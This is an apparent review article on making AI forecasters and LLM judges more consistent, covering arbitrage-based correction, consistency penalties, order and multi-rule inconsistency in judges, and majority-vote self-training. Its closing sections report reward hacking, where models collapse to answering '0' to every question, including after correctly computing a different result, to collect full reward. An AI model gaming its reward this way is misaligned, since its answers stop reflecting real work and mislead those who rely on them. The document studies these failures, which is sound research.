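When a trader profits from inconsistent forecasts, the prices after the trade are themselves consistent forecasts. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates related questions, gets an ordinary forecaster's answers to these and the original, trades the answers against one another, and returns the new price for the original question. The procedure can be repeated with the corrected forecaster in place of the ordinary one.

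One round of correction does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting the first forecast against the second gives about 0.55, and correcting the second against the third gives about 0.65, so the two still disagree. Repeating the correction narrows such gaps but quickly becomes expensive. Paleka and colleagues estimated that using all ten checks would cost about 2 cents per question for one round and $2,500 for four, so they tested only a few checks.

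The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds. The middle columns show the trader's average profit on each check.

| Corrected on | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
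| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the rule it targeted. Correcting for negation nearly eliminated contradictions between a claim and its denial, but it doubled violations on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

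A correction can create new contradictions because it treats each question separately. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to P, 0.4 to Q given P, and 0.2 to "P and Q". These satisfy the conditional rule, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the forecaster misreads the negation of "P and Q" and gives it 0.5 instead of 0.8. The correction then raises "P and Q" from 0.2 to 0.33, which fits better with the forecast for its negation but breaks the conditional rule.

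The corrections on paraphrase and expected evidence did lower the Brier score, by about 0.01. The expected-evidence correction also reduced the average violation on all ten checks. Averaging may explain the lower scores better than consistency does. The paraphrase correction averages several estimates of the same probability, and four rounds of the expected-evidence correction combine 13 forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 6.6% just by averaging ten runs of the same question. The improvement from 0.185 to 0.173 is proportionally about the same, although the models and questions were different.

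### Why a guaranteed profit doesn't guarantee a better forecast

These results are compatible with the dominance theorem because its guarantee covers only the total score on the whole group of questions, while ArbitrageForecaster returns just one of the forecasts. When the trader lowers the forecast for P from 0.5 to 0.45, the change improves that forecast's score on average only if the forecaster's answer about not-P contained useful information.

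Forecasts on negated questions may be less reliable. In the data of Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, although the two kinds of question are equally difficult in principle. The reported averages imply that if both forecasts in each pair were moved equally to make them sum to one, both scores would be about 0.152, so only the forecasts on negated questions would improve. If GPT-4o-mini handles negated questions even worse than GPT-5.1 does, that would explain why the negation correction made its forecasts less accurate, but nobody has tested this.

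### Training forecasters to be consistent

Another approach, proposed in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), is to use a trader's guaranteed profit as a training penalty. A computer can calculate this penalty efficiently without knowing any outcomes. It is zero only if the forecasts obey all the laws of probability for the events in question, so training needs no separate list of checks. Andrews presents the penalty as a supplement to other training signals.

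Yuan and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on what such a penalty does to accuracy. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast each question along with several related ones. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the whole group, including GPT-5.1's written reasons, and gave a revised probability for each question. They trained this second model to minimise

0.33 × Brier score + 0.33 × consistency penalty + 0.34 × squared change from the original forecast.

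The penalty covered negations, sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen, and nested events, such as winning by at least 5% and winning by at least 1%. The test used 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, after the release of both models. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations: probabilities that should sum to one | Violations: nested events |
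|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without GPT-5.1's written reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as the second model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts, by calculation | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent, without the reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

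The consistency penalty made the forecasts much more consistent but had no detectable effect on their accuracy (−9.3% versus −9.7%, p = 0.70). Access to the written reasons made a large difference to accuracy and very little to consistency, presumably because the second model could use them to decide which of two conflicting forecasts had better evidence behind it. In the last row, GPT-5.1 satisfied every constraint exactly, but its forecasts became slightly less accurate, despite an instruction in the prompt not to make arbitrary adjustments for the sake of consistency.

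The penalty may still help with questions that have no outcomes to train on. Yuan and colleagues calculated the Brier term only for the original questions, yet the Brier score on their negations fell from 0.176 to 0.141, close to the 0.138 on the originals. The consistency penalty may have transferred what the model learned from outcomes to the negated questions. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the model trained without it also became more consistent.

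Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, report a similar result outside forecasting. They had language models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers visible. A coherent model's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction, since its own answers contain no new information about the world. Fine-tuning the models with a penalty for such drift greatly reduced it, while accuracy stayed about the same.

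Training for accuracy can improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of past events, with no reward for consistency. Its forecasts became more accurate, and its consistency violations on questions about events up to 2028 fell by 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist measure.

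## Language-model judges trained to give the same verdict when the question is reframed

Yuan and colleagues' penalty made forecasts more consistent without making them measurably more accurate. Judges of written answers can be tested for consistency and accuracy in a similar way, but the right verdict is harder to establish because no later event settles which of two essays was better, and for some questions people do not agree on a right verdict.

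### How often judges contradict themselves

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a test of judges that uses no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are close in quality, like the answers a judge compares when its verdicts are used as reward to train a model. The judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders and may declare a tie. A pair counts as unstable if swapping the answers changes the verdict, including from a preference to a tie.

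Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable of thirteen judges, with 7% of pairs unstable in the easy version and 25% in the hard one. The figures were 14% and 44% for GPT-5-Chat, and 22% and 57% for Llama 3.1 8B. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Norman and colleagues found that judges in 2026 still had the problem, but their study used different benchmarks, so comparing the rates doesn't show how much judges have improved.

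Sage also measures how far a judge is from any consistent ranking. For each question, it finds the smallest number of the judge's 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Every unstable pair needs at least one change. On the hard version, 25% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 15 pairs are unstable, which accounts for 3.75 of its average 4.08 changes per question. For all thirteen judges, order swaps account for 89% to 98% of the changes on the hard version, and preference cycles and other ranking contradictions account for the rest.

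Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, looked for ranking contradictions in groups of four or five answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 7% of the groups of four and 15% of the groups of five contained at least one. With GPT-4o, the figures were 12% and 24%. In most of these contradictions, the judge called A and B equal and B and C equal but preferred one of A and C to the other, rather than ranking the answers in a cycle. As with the judges that Brocai and Becker tested, this isn't necessarily a mistake. It also arises partly because Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

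A judge can also score one answer higher and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison disagreed, including when the scores were equal but the judge had a preference. On a five-point scale, they found conflicts in 23% of pairs with Llama 3.1 70B, 28% with GPT-4o and 37% with Llama 3.2 3B. In Sage, GPT-5-Chat had the best agreement between scores and comparisons, at 78% in the easy version and 42% in the hard one. Answers of similar quality often get the same score, which probably explains much of the drop.

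### Using the judge's probabilities

TrustJudge reduces these contradictions without training the judge. It uses the probabilities the language model computes before printing a verdict. Suppose a judge puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5 for one answer, and 60% on 4 and 40% on 3 for another. The judge prints "4" for both, although the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. TrustJudge asks for a score out of 100, averages all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale.

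To compare two answers, TrustJudge adds the probabilities that the judge gives each verdict in both orders. For example, a judge might give 90% to A, 5% to B and 5% to a tie when A comes first, but 40% to A, 50% to B and 10% to a tie when B comes first. The usual procedure records this disagreement as a tie. TrustJudge gets totals of 1.3 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.15 for a tie, and chooses A. The result cannot depend on the order, since the totals include both.

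The table shows each judge before and after the change. A comparison is correct if it matches a reference verdict that people had checked.

| Judge | Conflicts between scores and comparisons | Groups of five with a ranking contradiction | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
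| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Consistency and accuracy both improved, but the gain in accuracy is hard to interpret. When the reference prefers one answer, a tie counts as wrong, and the original procedure produces a tie whenever the two orders disagree. Tossing a coin instead would get half of those pairs right. If Llama 3.2 3B had tied on 14% of pairs in this way, coin tosses would have raised its accuracy by seven points, as much as TrustJudge did. The judge's probabilities are probably more informative than a coin toss, but this comparison can't show by how much.

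The scores do not have this problem, and their accuracy barely changed. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference than the ordinary score about half the time (45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge).

Wang and colleagues also used the judge's scores to choose training examples for two small models. The finer scores raised the models' win rates by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with five-point scores, but by less than 2 points after adjusting for answer length.

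### Ranking judges without labels

Feng and colleagues use a proof and a set of correlations to argue that Sage can measure accuracy as well as consistency. The proof assumes that the answers to each question have a true ranking. Because that ranking is consistent, a judge must have at least as many wrong verdicts as the minimum number that would have to change to make its verdicts consistent. By this bound, at least 14% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and at least 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's are wrong on the hard version of Sage.

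This is only a lower bound. The length-preferring judge needs no changes, so its bound is zero, but it could still get most of its verdicts wrong.

Across the thirteen judges, the share of unstable pairs correlated strongly with error rates. The rank correlation was 0.80 with the error rate on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is correct and the other is only superficially appealing, and 0.89 with the error rate on 599 labelled questions from RewardBench 2. With only thirteen judges, the 95% confidence interval around 0.89 is wide, from roughly 0.65 to 0.97. General ability may again explain much of the correlation, because the judges range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of it may also be arithmetic, since every unstable pair contains at least one wrong verdict.

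The ranking seems good enough to separate strong judges from weak ones, but it is less convincing for judges of similar quality or judges built in different ways. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, ranks above both a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and GPT-5-Chat. It may be the better judge, but confirming this would require labels.

Feng and colleagues' case against human labels is also hard to reconcile with their use of human-labelled benchmarks to validate Sage. They report that graduate students' verdicts were unstable on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones, and conclude that human annotation is an unreliable standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so the human figures measure disagreement between people, while the model figures measure inconsistency within a single judge.

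Feng and colleagues also found that unstable pairs fell by 16% when a judge wrote a marking guide for each question and used it for every pair of answers. They take this as evidence that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. They also tested six judges that other developers had fine-tuned on preference data, and five were more stable than the models they were built from. Skywork-Critic was unstable on 44% of hard pairs, compared with 57% for the original Llama 3.1 8B. Training on right answers seems to improve consistency somewhat, both in these judges and in the forecaster that Chandak and colleagues trained on past events.

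### Rewarding the right verdict in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined the two aims in one reward. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama models to reason about two answers and then choose the better one. They trained the models on 22,000 pairs built so that the better answer was known. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, which produced a worse answer to the original.

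Whitehouse and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders. The basic reward was 1 for each correct verdict. Their "consistency reward" was 1 only if the judge was correct in both orders, so a judge that was wrong both times earned nothing, even though it was consistent.

A little algebra shows what each part contributes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the judge is correct in the two orders, and suppose the two verdicts are sampled independently. The expected rewards are

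correct verdicts: p₁ + p₂
correct in both orders: p₁p₂
same answer in both orders: p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The third line is a pure consistency reward, which J1 does not use. Its slope with respect to p₁ is 2p₂ − 1, so training makes the judge more accurate in the first order if it is right more than half the time in the second, and less accurate if it is right less than half the time. Training would push a judge that starts at 20% accuracy in both orders toward being wrong every time.

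J1's reward rises with accuracy in one order at a rate equal to the accuracy in the other. That rate is never negative, so becoming less accurate never increases the reward. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. Under the basic reward, a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy adds the same amount in either order. Under J1's reward, it adds 0.09 in the weak order and 0.03 in the strong one. The consistency requirement thus directs training at the position bias, while the labels determine which verdict the judge settles on. The training signal is weak on hard pairs, however. If the judge is right 10% of the time in both orders, a ten-point gain in one of them adds only 0.01.

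On JudgeBench, where a verdict had to be correct in both orders to count, the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 48.6% to 60.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model from 32.3% to 42.0%. Guessing independently in each order would score 25%. Because this measure rewards consistency as well as accuracy, the results on PPE Correctness are more informative. That benchmark shows each pair in one random order, so consistency between orders does not affect the score. The larger model still improved from 65.7% to 72.9%, and the smaller one from 54.7% to 59.2%.

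Much of J1's improvement over the untrained model probably comes from the labels. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, learned from the same 22,000 pairs by a different training method. At the larger size it scored 70.2%, achieving more than half of J1's improvement. At the smaller size it did slightly worse than the untrained model, so the training method evidently mattered more there. J1 differs from EvalPlanner in several ways, including its use of reinforcement learning, so the comparison sets a rough limit on what the both-orders requirement could have added but doesn't isolate its effect.

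Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. The reward therefore didn't have to enforce consistency between orders and depended only on correctness. It was 1 if the judge gave the better answer the higher score.

### One rule at a time or fifty-seven at once

Everyone agrees that the order of two answers should not affect a judge's verdict, but it is less clear what should happen when a judge reads a rule on its own and then as part of a long list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using a simplified version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Their version has 57 short rules, from "Do not encourage self-harm" to "Be warm".

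Six language-model judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, read 500 chatbot conversations. For each conversation, they decided in one request whether the reply broke any of 57 rules, and in separate requests whether it broke each individual rule. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot gave a dose and suggested trying it. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

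Liao and colleagues code "yes, there is a violation" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. A judge is inconsistent on conversation s if

Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s),

where Y_C is its verdict on the whole ruleset, Y_c is its verdict on rule c alone, and the maximum runs over all the rules. In other words, breaking any rule should count as breaking the ruleset. The inconsistency rate is the share of conversations for which this equality fails. It rose from between 10% and 30% with two rules to between 40% and 80% with all 57, depending on the judge.

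Nearly all the significant shifts were toward leniency. When Liao and colleagues made the judges list a verdict for each of the 57 rules before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. The judges were therefore combining their verdicts correctly but interpreting individual rules differently when the rules were presented together. Requiring the list reduced inconsistency for three judges, increased it for two and made no difference for the sixth.

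Some of the growth with ruleset size is built into the measure. Suppose a judge that sees each rule alone has an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation. It will raise at least one false alarm in 4% of conversations with two rules and in 68% of conversations with 57. Liao and colleagues checked that random variation was not the main cause by taking majority verdicts over five runs. That would not remove a false alarm that recurs on every run, and some rules are likely to produce these. For example, a judge that considers only the rule "Be creative" might well fail a plain answer about melatonin.

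So the lenient verdict may sometimes be the better one. Liao and colleagues note that courts are expected to interpret each provision of a statute in the light of the others. In one of their examples, though, the strict verdict is surely right. A chatbot told a passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B called this encouragement of illegal behaviour when given only the rule against it, and "safe behavior" when given all the rules. In another example, the lenient verdict is at least defensible. A student wanted to measure a plane's altitude with a laser pointer, and the chatbot told the student not to aim at aircraft and described other ways to measure distance. The same judge found an information hazard when given one rule and no violation when given 57.

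Leniency matters most for rules that are supposed to be absolute. The real Model Spec ranks its rules, and users and developers cannot override those at the highest level. Liao and colleagues showed the judges this ranking and counted only two kinds of inconsistency, missed violations of the highest-level rules and violations that no single rule supported. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of conversations.

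### Training the two verdicts to agree

Liao and colleagues then trained one of the judges, Gemma 4 31B, to bring its ruleset verdicts into line with its rule-by-rule verdicts. They first asked the untrained model about each rule twice and kept the answers fixed as the target. The reward for a ruleset verdict was the estimated probability that it matched the maximum of the separate verdicts. For the verdict "yes", this is

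1 − ∏ P(the verdict on rule c is not "yes"),

where the product runs over all the rules. If the model said "yes" both times to any rule, the reward for "yes" is 1. If it said "yes" once and "no" once to each of three rules, and "no" to the rest, the reward is still 1 − (½)³ = 0.875. A few doubtful violations among 57 rules are enough to make "yes" the profitable answer.

On 500 conversations not used in training, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained model changed 36.4% of its ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. Liao and colleagues intended the ruleset verdicts to change, so they had added a separate penalty to keep the verdicts on individual rules close to the original model's. Without it, the model could have reached agreement by changing those instead. The trained model also examined the rules in more depth, and the average length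 of its reasoning rose from about 1,600 tokens (word fragments) to about 2,200.

The same recipe also substantially reduced inconsistency in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, but the model changed 81.6% of its ruleset verdicts and ended up answering "yes" almost every time. If the separate verdicts nearly always include a violation, answering this way makes the ruleset verdict agree with them, but it also makes that verdict useless for telling good replies from bad ones.

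None of these numbers measures accuracy. Liao and colleagues state that the Model Spec has no ground truth in this sense, and that training the rule-by-rule verdicts to agree with the ruleset verdict would be "equally valid". That would have produced a judge that was just as consistent but much more lenient. The direction of training therefore affects the verdict on a large share of conversations, and the inconsistency rate can't be used to choose between the two directions. They leave to future work the question of how training with the more consistent judge affects a model.

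Some evidence supports training a judge's verdicts on many criteria toward its own verdicts on single ones. On RubricEval, a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, judges did better when they checked one criterion at a time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains judges this way, and they became more consistent across several datasets and model families. The reasoning is that a model may have an ability that it fails to use when the task gets complicated. This is plausible for a judge that loses track of a long list of criteria, but less so for one that reads a criterion too strictly when it sees that criterion alone. Yu and colleagues suggest combining their method with reward-model training to make judges accurate as well as consistent.

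Liao and colleagues also tried changing the rules instead of the judge, using an automated procedure that revised the ruleset to reduce disagreement among twelve ways of interpreting it. Two revised rulesets made 17.8% and 21.4% of the test conversations newly consistent, and made 4.0% newly inconsistent. One improved consistency partly by adding a rule for settling conflicts, which puts the user's explicit instructions first and the safety and legal rules second. In the original Model Spec, however, a user cannot override the most important safety rules. Liao and colleagues judged both revisions to be valid readings of their unranked list of rules, but warn that people should check any ruleset the procedure produces.

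### Judges that become more accurate and less stable

Researchers can use human labels to check whether more consistent verdicts are also better. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh et al., 2026) contains 141 instructions with 653 separate requirements, such as "avoid the letter e" or "write exactly two sentences". Annotators decided whether a model's response met each requirement fully, partly or not at all. Language-model judges then did the same, five times with random sampling and again with reworded prompts and responses.

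The responses met 555 of the 653 requirements, so a judge that always answers "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time and never change its verdict. The table compares this hypothetical judge with some real ones. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge identifies each of the three labels and weights them equally, so judges that ignore the rare labels score poorly.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdicts that varied over five runs |
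|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |

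Only three of the eleven configurations that Lee and colleagues tested had higher plain accuracy than the constant judge, which approves everything. Anyone selecting judges by accuracy and stability on this kind of data would therefore tend to favor a judge like that.

Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly more accurate when it reasoned before answering, but almost five times as many of its verdicts varied between runs. Under a consistency penalty, it would therefore score worse with reasoning, despite being more accurate. Lee and colleagues also found that, in many cases, rewording made about as many wrong verdicts right as right verdicts wrong. Training a judge to repeat its first verdict would therefore have little effect on its accuracy, on average.

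Liao and colleagues found that inconsistency rises steadily with the number of requirements, but Lee and colleagues found that most judges' verdicts varied most between runs when there were only two. The studies measure inconsistency differently, however. Lee and colleagues count changes in the verdict on each requirement, with the full list always in view, whereas Liao and colleagues count a judge as inconsistent if its verdict changes on even one of 57 rules.

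### When scores can recover the true ranking

Developers often use a judge to rank several models when they have no labels to check it against. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask when this can work in principle. They assume unlimited data, which removes random error and leaves only systematic error.

Suppose the judge marks each answer right or wrong. Let a be the probability that it marks a right answer as right, and b the probability that it marks a wrong answer as right. A model whose true share of right answers is π will then receive a share of

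γ = b + (a − b)π.

If the judge is more likely to mark a right answer correct (probability a) than a wrong one (probability b), a model with higher true accuracy π always has a higher share γ of its answers marked correct. The ranking is therefore correct even when the judge is poor. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, a model that is right 80% of the time is marked correct 64% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time is marked correct 58% of the time. The true percentages cannot be recovered from the marks, because many combinations of a, b and π produce the same marks.

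This depends on a and b being the same for every model, an assumption that Vossler and colleagues call constancy. It fails if the judge favours one model's style. For example, a judge might accept 90% of right answers from both of two models, but 50% of the first model's wrong answers, because they are long and confident, and 10% of the second's. If the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 70%, the judge accepts 74% of the first model's answers and 66% of the second's. This reverses their ranking, even if the judge gives the same marks every time. Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking can also be recovered when judges are inconsistent only about their own answers, provided there are at least two judges and four models.

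With three or more marks, the guarantee fails even under constancy. Imagine that a judge marks 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 60 | 30 | 2.2 |
| Model Y | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2.1 |

If the judge is accurate, X is better. But the judge may give a 3 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2, such as those with tidy formatting. Then X really has 10 ones, 90 twos and no threes, averaging 1.9. Y has 40 ones, 15 twos and 45 threes, averaging 2.05, so Y is better. The judge's marks are identical in both cases, and more answers from the same models would not help distinguish them. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges does not remove the problem in general.

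They recommend stating assumptions about the judge as prior probabilities and checking how much the ranking changes under different assumptions. When models differ greatly, their order often stays the same under any reasonable assumptions. When models are close, it helps to know how often the judge gives each mark to answers of each true quality, because the true averages can then be calculated. Estimating those rates directly requires a sample of answers whose correct marks are known.

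## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model can also act as its own judge. In majority-vote reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question many times. The training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that reached it. The method works without ground-truth answers, but the questions must have short final answers that a program can compare, as in mathematics problems.

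*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the test questions without access to the correct answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and each solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Training on 32 of these solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely. The updated model then writes new solutions, which are scored the same way.

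### Sharpening what is already there

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a round of this training does to a single question. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If training fully maximised the reward, minus the usual penalty with weight β for drifting from the current model, the new share would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

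This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A real update goes only part of the way.

Suppose each round doubles the odds of the model's most common answer. On one question, the model gives the right answer 50% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and other answers 20% of the time. Over five rounds, the share of right answers rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. On a second question, the model gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Over the same five rounds, the share of that wrong answer rises to 97%, and the share of right answers falls below 2%. If 70% of the questions are like the first and 30% are like the second, average accuracy rises from 44% to 68%. If the proportions are reversed, it falls from 36% to 30%.

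*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives the average push for the simplest case, with two possible answers and three attempts. If the right answer has probability p, the push toward it is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The factor 2p − 1 also determined whether a pure consistency reward would make a judge better or worse. As with internal coherence maximization, any correct information must come from what the model learned in pretraining.

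He and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. They used a related reward, the model's confidence in its whole solution. On 22 of the problems, training strengthened the model's original answer, whether it was right or wrong, and only on the other three did it change whether the top answer was right.

### The gains

Zuo and colleagues report that this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model had started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its votes probably carried little information.

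If training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, it could at best raise accuracy to that of the original model's majority vote. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a smaller model ended more than 20 points above that level, so training on some questions must have helped with others. Some of the gain may have come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Before training, the smaller model scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level, a difference that is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its solutions to the easiest problems also shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620, with a limit of 3,072. Training probably taught the model to finish its solutions and state its answers.

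Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call the "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because a wrong attempt correctly earns 0 whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if that answer is also wrong. But a high share of correct rewards can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and the other 50 each give a different wrong answer. Then 50 of the 64 rewards, or 78%, are correct, but every attempt that earns a 1 is wrong.

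### The collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets and tested it on separate competition problems. After training on two of the sets, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose about as fast as with correct answers for 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. After the collapse, the model responded to almost every question with essentially random text followed by the same final answer.

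A model can maximize this reward by ending every attempt at every question with "0", since the attempts then all agree and each earns 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

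Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote can damage its final answers without damaging its reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models whose mathematics performance collapsed under this training scored about the same on coding and general-knowledge tests as they had before the collapse. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, however, the reasoning deteriorated too.

To find settings that would prevent the collapse, He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, and tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of attempts. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through DAPO. The failures differed with the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short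 solutions, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetitive text.

Agreement can rise faster than accuracy well before a collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared two rewards on AIME 2024, one based on voting among the model's attempts and the other on correct answers. Agreement among the attempts rose much faster with the voting reward, without a matching gain in accuracy.

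### What separates gain from collapse

Starting accuracy matters, as the numerical example suggests. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller model on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes. Accuracy was close to that of training on all of DAPO with correct answers. They could choose the easy problems without labels by picking those on which the largest share of attempts agreed.

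The number of training problems also affects whether reward hacking occurs. He et al. trained for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO. Training was stable with 32 and 128 problems, but subsets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. One reason is that once all the attempts at a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce. A small set soon reaches this point, while a large one still has problems on which the attempts disagree.

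Ding explains why those undecided problems drag one another toward a common answer. In Ding's model, the log-odds of one of two answers to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a bias that all the problems share, such as a leaning toward a particular number, and λ is the strength of its influence. At first, different problems lean different ways and their effects on v nearly cancel. But if v happens to drift toward one answer, that answer wins more votes on every undecided problem, which pushes v further in the same direction. Problems on which the model is already confident resist the push. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, so becoming confident takes N times as long, while v grows at the same rate whatever N is. Above some critical N, the shared bias wins and every problem gets the same answer.

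Ding's simulations show this threshold, and in them models that start out confident never collapse. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A bonus for using different answers on different problems stopped the network from favouring a single answer, but the network then collapsed in another way and still lost accuracy.

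Training can remain stable even when a model is learning wrong answers. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the original model usually agreed on a wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers to these problems was correct, and the model gave its wrong answers with more confidence. Training still remained stable and even improved accuracy on other competition problems.

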